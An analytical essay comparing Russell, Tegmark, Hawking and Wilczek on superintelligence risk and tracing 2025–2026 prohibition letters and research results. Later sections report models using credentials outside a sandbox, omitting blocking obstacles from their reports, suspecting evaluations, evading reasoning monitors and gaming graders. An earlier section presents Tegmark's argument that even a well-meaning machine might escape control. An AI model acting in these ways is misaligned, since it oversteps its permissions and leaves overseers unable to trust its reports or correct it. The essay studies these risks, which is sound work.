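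The off-switch game models a single decision, and none of this proves that Russell's approach will fail in practice. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant on a related game in the video game Minecraft, where it helps a person construct a building without knowing the design in advance. They showed that even fairly complex games of this kind are tractable. But a building in Minecraft has a definite finished form, and no one can say the same of human preferences in general.

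### Tegmark and competence without malice

In *Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete*, Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as people. AGI's real risk, he writes, "isn't malice but competence". People who build a hydroelectric dam flood ants' nests because the nests are in the way, not because they hate ants. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, so a superintelligence would achieve its goals whenever they conflicted with human ones.

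So far Tegmark's argument is close to Russell's, but he worries more than Russell does in his essay about machines that obey their owners. He compares a perfectly obedient superintelligence to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, because it would efficiently carry out its owner's goals, whatever they were. Even if the control problem were solved, the question of who gives the orders would remain, a concern close to Wilczek's fear of private AI armies.

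He also fears that AI will make people obsolete. He argues that affordable AGI would by definition do every job more cheaply than people, so anyone who promises that displaced workers will always find well-paid new jobs is in effect predicting that AI researchers will fail. He thinks society is heading there anyway, because companies want profits, scientists are curious, and everyone would like medicine to improve.

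The argument is too hasty, because a machine that can do any cognitive task still can't do every job. Many jobs need a body, and customers may want a human for some of them. Tegmark partly concedes this in Scientific American, where he expects kindergarten teachers and massage therapists to keep their jobs much longer than tax preparers. Still, an economy in which people are paid mainly for being human would be strange, and he is right that new jobs won't necessarily replace old ones just because they have in the past.

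Tegmark also expects very large benefits from AGI, which he thinks could help end disease and poverty and let life spread through the universe for billions of years. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) places this in a history of life, which he defines as "a self-replicating information-processing system" (quoted in Axios, *Life's third act*, 2017). Bacteria can't redesign their bodies or their behaviour within a lifetime. People can redesign their behaviour by learning, and the third stage of life could also redesign its body. The book describes a dozen possible outcomes, including some where people flourish alongside machines and others where machines keep people like zoo animals.

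It also contains a good argument for why even a friendly machine might escape. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being the only adult in a world of small children, who have locked the adult up and want help running things. The adult might wish the children well and still try to get out, because giving them advice from inside would be so slow. Good intentions would therefore not be enough to keep a machine under control, although they would make its escape less frightening.

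In these years Tegmark was impatient with pessimism. In an essay for NPR, he compared humanity to someone who describes her future as "perhaps in a cancer ward, or in jail" (Tegmark, 2017). He wanted people to decide what future they would like and then work out how to avoid the pitfalls.

By October 2025 Tegmark sounded much harsher. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he described superintelligence as a new robot species and asked why anyone would build it. He said people dominate tigers, and keep them in cages, because people are smarter. Asked whether people could pull the plug, he answered "No" and compared the idea to unplugging a heat-seeking missile in flight. He also said he did not want his two-year-old son to become economically obsolete, even if humanity survived. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal profiled him as a campaigner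 whose work on AI safety had reached the pope and Elon Musk.

In 2019 he wanted superintelligence with the right goals. By 2025 he still expected AI to bring benefits, but he wanted them to come from tools that people can control, such as AI that cures cancer or prevents traffic accidents. He treated superintelligence as a rival to those tools.

Pinker had already objected to the comparison with animals. He argues that people dominate other species because natural selection gave them a drive to compete as well as intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He adds that a machine without human helpers would be "an impotent brain in a vat". His first point works against the tiger comparison, but not against the one with the ants and the dam, where the harm requires only a goal that conflicts with someone else's. His second point is less reassuring now than it was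 in 2019, because companies now routinely connect AI systems to the internet and let them run software.

The missile is a poor comparison too. Nobody can unplug a missile because it was built to be hard to stop and has already been fired, whereas the owners of a computer in a data centre control its power supply. Tegmark must also claim that a superintelligence would copy itself elsewhere or persuade the owners to leave it on. That seems plausible for a machine that outperforms everyone at persuasion and computer security, but the comparison only assumes that the machine would do this.

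Pinker's advice for dealing with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "Don't build one," which he meant as a reason not to worry. Six years later, Tegmark used much the same advice to argue for action on superintelligence.

### Hawking and the speed of evolution

Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, in response to a question about a new communication system he was trying, which learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he found such primitive AI very useful, but said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while people, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete".

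Hawking's argument is about rates of change. Human brains take many thousands of years to change noticeably, but a machine that can redesign itself might change in days, so people would eventually lose any lead they had at the start. The argument doesn't depend on the machine having a misspecified objective. But Hawking went straight from "couldn't compete" to "would be superseded", without explaining why machines that surpass people in ability would also harm them.

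At the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, said that AI might develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. This sounds more like a film plot than Russell's account, in which the machine pursues the goal people gave it. Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after his death, is closer to Russell's and Tegmark's views. In it he argues that the danger is competence rather than malice, and uses the same example of ants and a hydroelectric project.

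Hawking was also hopeful. In the Cambridge speech he repeated the main hopes of the 2014 article and added that AI might help undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. He also warned that AI could bring "new ways for the few to oppress the many", a danger unrelated to runaway machines. He did not claim to know how it would turn out, and he was glad that researchers had started to study the question.

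The usual objection is that machines would not improve as fast as Hawking feared. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chat program Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Pinker's reason is that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by testing its ideas against it, and thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments on people or materials. This is a good argument against a machine becoming all-knowing overnight. It is weaker against a machine that improves its own software, because many of those tests can be run inside a computer. Hawking's argument also requires only that machines change faster than human biology, which changes very slowly.

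The comparison with biological evolution may understate people's ability to compete with machines. People have always relied on tools, schools and institutions too, and these can change within a generation. Wilczek also expects people to merge with their devices. Hawking himself predicted in *Brief Answers* that some people would use genetic engineering to improve their intelligence, even if it was illegal, and that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with them. If he was right, biological evolution could speed up, though people, unlike machines, would still have to wait for each new generation to grow up.

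## Where the four disagree, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Hawking feared that machines would improve too quickly for people to keep up, while Wilczek expected people to have generations to adapt. That much time would let people make mistakes with machines and learn from them. Without it, they may have to work out how to make machines safe before building them, as Russell argues, or hold off building them, as Tegmark now argues.

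### How soon superintelligence could come

In 2019 Wilczek thought machines were "decades, if not centuries" away from overtaking human intelligence, because engineers had nothing like the brain's dense, self-growing connections. Results from late 2026 count against that reason. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

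These systems run on conventional digital chips, not on circuits that grow like an infant's brain. In the 2019 talk, Wilczek said that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had mattered to AI at least as much as clever algorithms. But he seems to have underestimated how much further the same kind of hardware could go.

The proofs don't show that superintelligence is close, though. Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Even there, OpenAI solved or made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 problems, and *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) puts the number tried at about 4,000. No mathematician could match that, but superintelligence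 would have to beat people at nearly everything else too.

The evidence on self-improvement matters more to the dispute because it bears on the runaway that the four described in 2014. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

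Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Even if the estimate is right, one doubling is compatible with very different timelines. Suppose superintelligence was 60 years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles once and stays there, it is 30 years away, which is still "decades". If the pace keeps doubling every year, it is about five years away, because five years at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old pace add up to 62 years of progress at the old pace. METR measured something like the first doubling. According to Mowshowitz, it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but that is far from showing that the pace will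 keep doubling.

OpenAI's figures also show fast but uneven progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models. This fits the idea, implicit in Wilczek's list of human advantages, that machines will overtake people in one ability after another, though a doubling in seven months is faster than he had in mind. However, completing a two-hour task that somebody else has chosen is still far from carrying out a research programme that lasts for years.

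Some researchers still expect slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is 21 years after Wilczek's talk and leaves half the probability for later years, so "decades" may still prove right, though "centuries" now looks very hard to defend. Tegmark expects less time. He told The World in October 2025 that people in the field were guessing two, five or ten years and had mostly stopped saying 50 or 100, although he called himself "very humble" about the date.

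Russell's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. In *Human Compatible* he argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would suggest waiting 49 years to act. He also distrusts confident predictions that a technology is far off. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and by the next day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

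Russell is right that distance alone is no reason to wait. But his asteroid comparison makes preparation look easier than it is, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas nobody in 2019 knew what a superintelligence would be like. Early work might have gone into making the wrong kind of machine safe. Wilczek distrusts attempts to solve complicated problems without practical experience, so he could accept Russell's argument about timing and still doubt how much anyone can usefully do in advance.

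### Whether experience can make machines safe

Wilczek and Russell agree that nobody can write morality down as a list of rules for machines, and both want machines to learn from people. Wilczek expects much of the correction to come from people and machines living together. In 2019 he called for "a feeling of humility" and for the two to evolve side by side. He said that learning from the world may look slow and inefficient, but is worth the trouble because it provides so much information. When Seth Lloyd joked that people should practise being nice to AIs before letting them "appoint our president", Wilczek agreed.

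Russell thinks some of the safety work has to come before a very capable machine is built, because people may not be able to correct the machine unless its makers designed it to be unsure what people want. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the same point in a comment on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal that Russell also signed. He warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

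For a faulty car or chatbot, the two approaches can work together, but they conflict if a machine's faults stay hidden until it is too powerful to fix.

Some evidence from 2026 favours Wilczek. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Bad behaviour showed up in one model and became much rarer in a later one, which is roughly what learning by experience should look like.

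But in two of OpenAI's tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduce these omissions. Such omissions are still worrying because people can't correct problems they don't hear about.

The models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), describes more signs of such awareness. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

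This makes the falling rates harder to interpret. A learner who drives carefully with an examiner in the car has shown that she can drive carefully, but not how she will drive alone. A model might behave just as well outside a test, but if its output mentions the possibility of a test in 96 cases out of 100, only four cases are left for checking whether it behaves differently.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *"Sock puppets"* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. The three-year figure is a personal judgement, and the improvements in the sandbox don't obviously support it. His account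 of how training creates the risk is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a date.

It is also awkward for Wilczek, who took from Hume the principle that incentives drive behaviour. By that principle, a machine will learn whatever its experience rewards. If graders reward answers that look honest, the machine may learn to look honest. In Russell's terms, a high score from the graders is a misspecified objective.

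Russell's alternative is not yet proven either. Researchers have tried assistants like those he proposes in settings such as Minecraft, but a machine that learns what people want from their approval could also learn to win that approval. The 2026 results show that companies can reduce the faults they can see. They are much weaker evidence that companies will see the faults that matter most, and on that point the evidence fits Russell's view better than Wilczek's.

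### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, seven years after Hawking's death, Wilczek, Russell and Tegmark went beyond calling for research and signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

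The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, the date its newsletter gives in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and Fortune (2025) reported it that morning. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, although it still says the launch took place "today". The statement later passed 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed, but that no corporate leader at any of the three did.

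Tegmark was then the institute's president, so he was once again an organiser as well as a signatory. In the press release he says that 95% of Americans are against a race to superintelligence and that experts would like it banned. The first claim overstates the institute's own poll, in which 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. The more relevant figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

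Russell, by contrast, says in his comment for Hardin that the same sentence is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. An earlier letter had asked for a pause in training large models, and in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell says that people misread it as a ban on AI research.

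Russell's reading is reasonable, but his requirement would work much like Tegmark's ban until someone sets a test of safety and decides who judges whether scientists agree. The statement does neither. Governments forbid companies to sell a new medicine until they have shown that it is safe, and few people call this a ban on medicine, but drug companies know what a trial has to show.

The policy analyst Dean Ball criticised this vagueness. As Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball thought that enforcing the prohibition everywhere would require a global body with alarming powers, and he didn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier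 to put into practice. His argument is stronger, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody can reliably tell beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence.

Even the definition of superintelligence differs between the statement and its press release. The statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". Machines could meet the press release's definition years before they meet the preamble's.

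Tegmark has a better answer to people who think the technology is inevitable. He told The World that human cloning could have been very profitable, yet scientists and the public rejected it and governments eventually banned it. Cloning was easier to give up because no large industry already depended on it, but the example shows that societies can reject a potentially profitable technology.

### Why Wilczek might have signed

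Hardin lists Wilczek among the Nobel laureates who signed, but quotes no reason from him. His praise of ChatGPT in the CERN interview is consistent with signing, because the call to prohibit superintelligence does not oppose AI tools in general. Its preamble begins by saying that such tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and the press release calls for more of them.

Wilczek's long forecast is also compatible with signing. Mowshowitz points out that if superintelligence is many years away, a sensible version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime. Someone who still expected a wait of decades could therefore sign without giving up much. The reason to sign would be stronger for someone who had come to expect superintelligence much sooner, because a prohibition might restore the long period of coexistence that Wilczek was counting on. His signature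 is consistent with either forecast, so we can't tell from it whether he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive.

The 2025 call is harder to reconcile with Wilczek's hopes for the distant future, when he expected "cyborgs and superminds" to take the lead. Tegmark finds this sort of prospect repellent. Speaking to The World, he objected to the idea that his son might merge with machines because "some tech bro in San Francisco" had decided it. He also compared building superintelligence to letting aliens invade, a picture Wilczek had rejected in 2015.

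Wilczek and Tegmark could both sign the 2025 statement because it doesn't say whether superintelligence should eventually be built. It would allow development to go ahead once scientists and the public were satisfied. Wilczek might regard the prohibition as a delay on the way to something good, while Tegmark talks as though he would be content if it were never lifted.

### The other letters

Wilczek has been a much less regular signatory than the other two since 2023.

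| Letter | What it asks for | Russell | Tegmark | Wilczek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
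| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until the two conditions hold | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Not on the initial list | Signed | Not on the initial list |

TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* names Tegmark among those who signed the pause letter. He and Russell also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, *Statement on AI Risk*. Wilczek is not among the prominent names on that statement or on the red lines call, but both have longer lists of signatories.

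The red lines call is closer to his old worries than the statement he did sign. Its organisers give examples of possible limits without endorsing any of them. One is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Another, the "termination principle", would forbid systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them, which would make Russell's off-switch a legal requirement. The call was for an agreement to be in force by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* said from the beginning that American opposition made concrete results unlikely.

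By the summer of 2026, such appeals had shifted to AI that improves itself. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, describes two appeals from that July. Participants in a Nobel laureates' assembly wanted to prevent AI from improving itself fully automatically without the means to monitor and halt it. Then more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. Clarke doesn't name Wilczek, Russell or Tegmark in connection with either appeal.

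The November 2026 letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Tegmark went further, calling Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). METR's findings partly support his charge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

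The initial list did not include Russell, but it did include Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Berkeley centre Russell founded, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell's co-author on the off-switch game. *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, November 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, so Russell or Wilczek may have joined later. Steven Pinker, whose name came first on the list, had spent years arguing that fears like Tegmark's were self-refuting, but someone who doesn't expect a machine takeover can still object to a company that warns of one while racing to build the technology.
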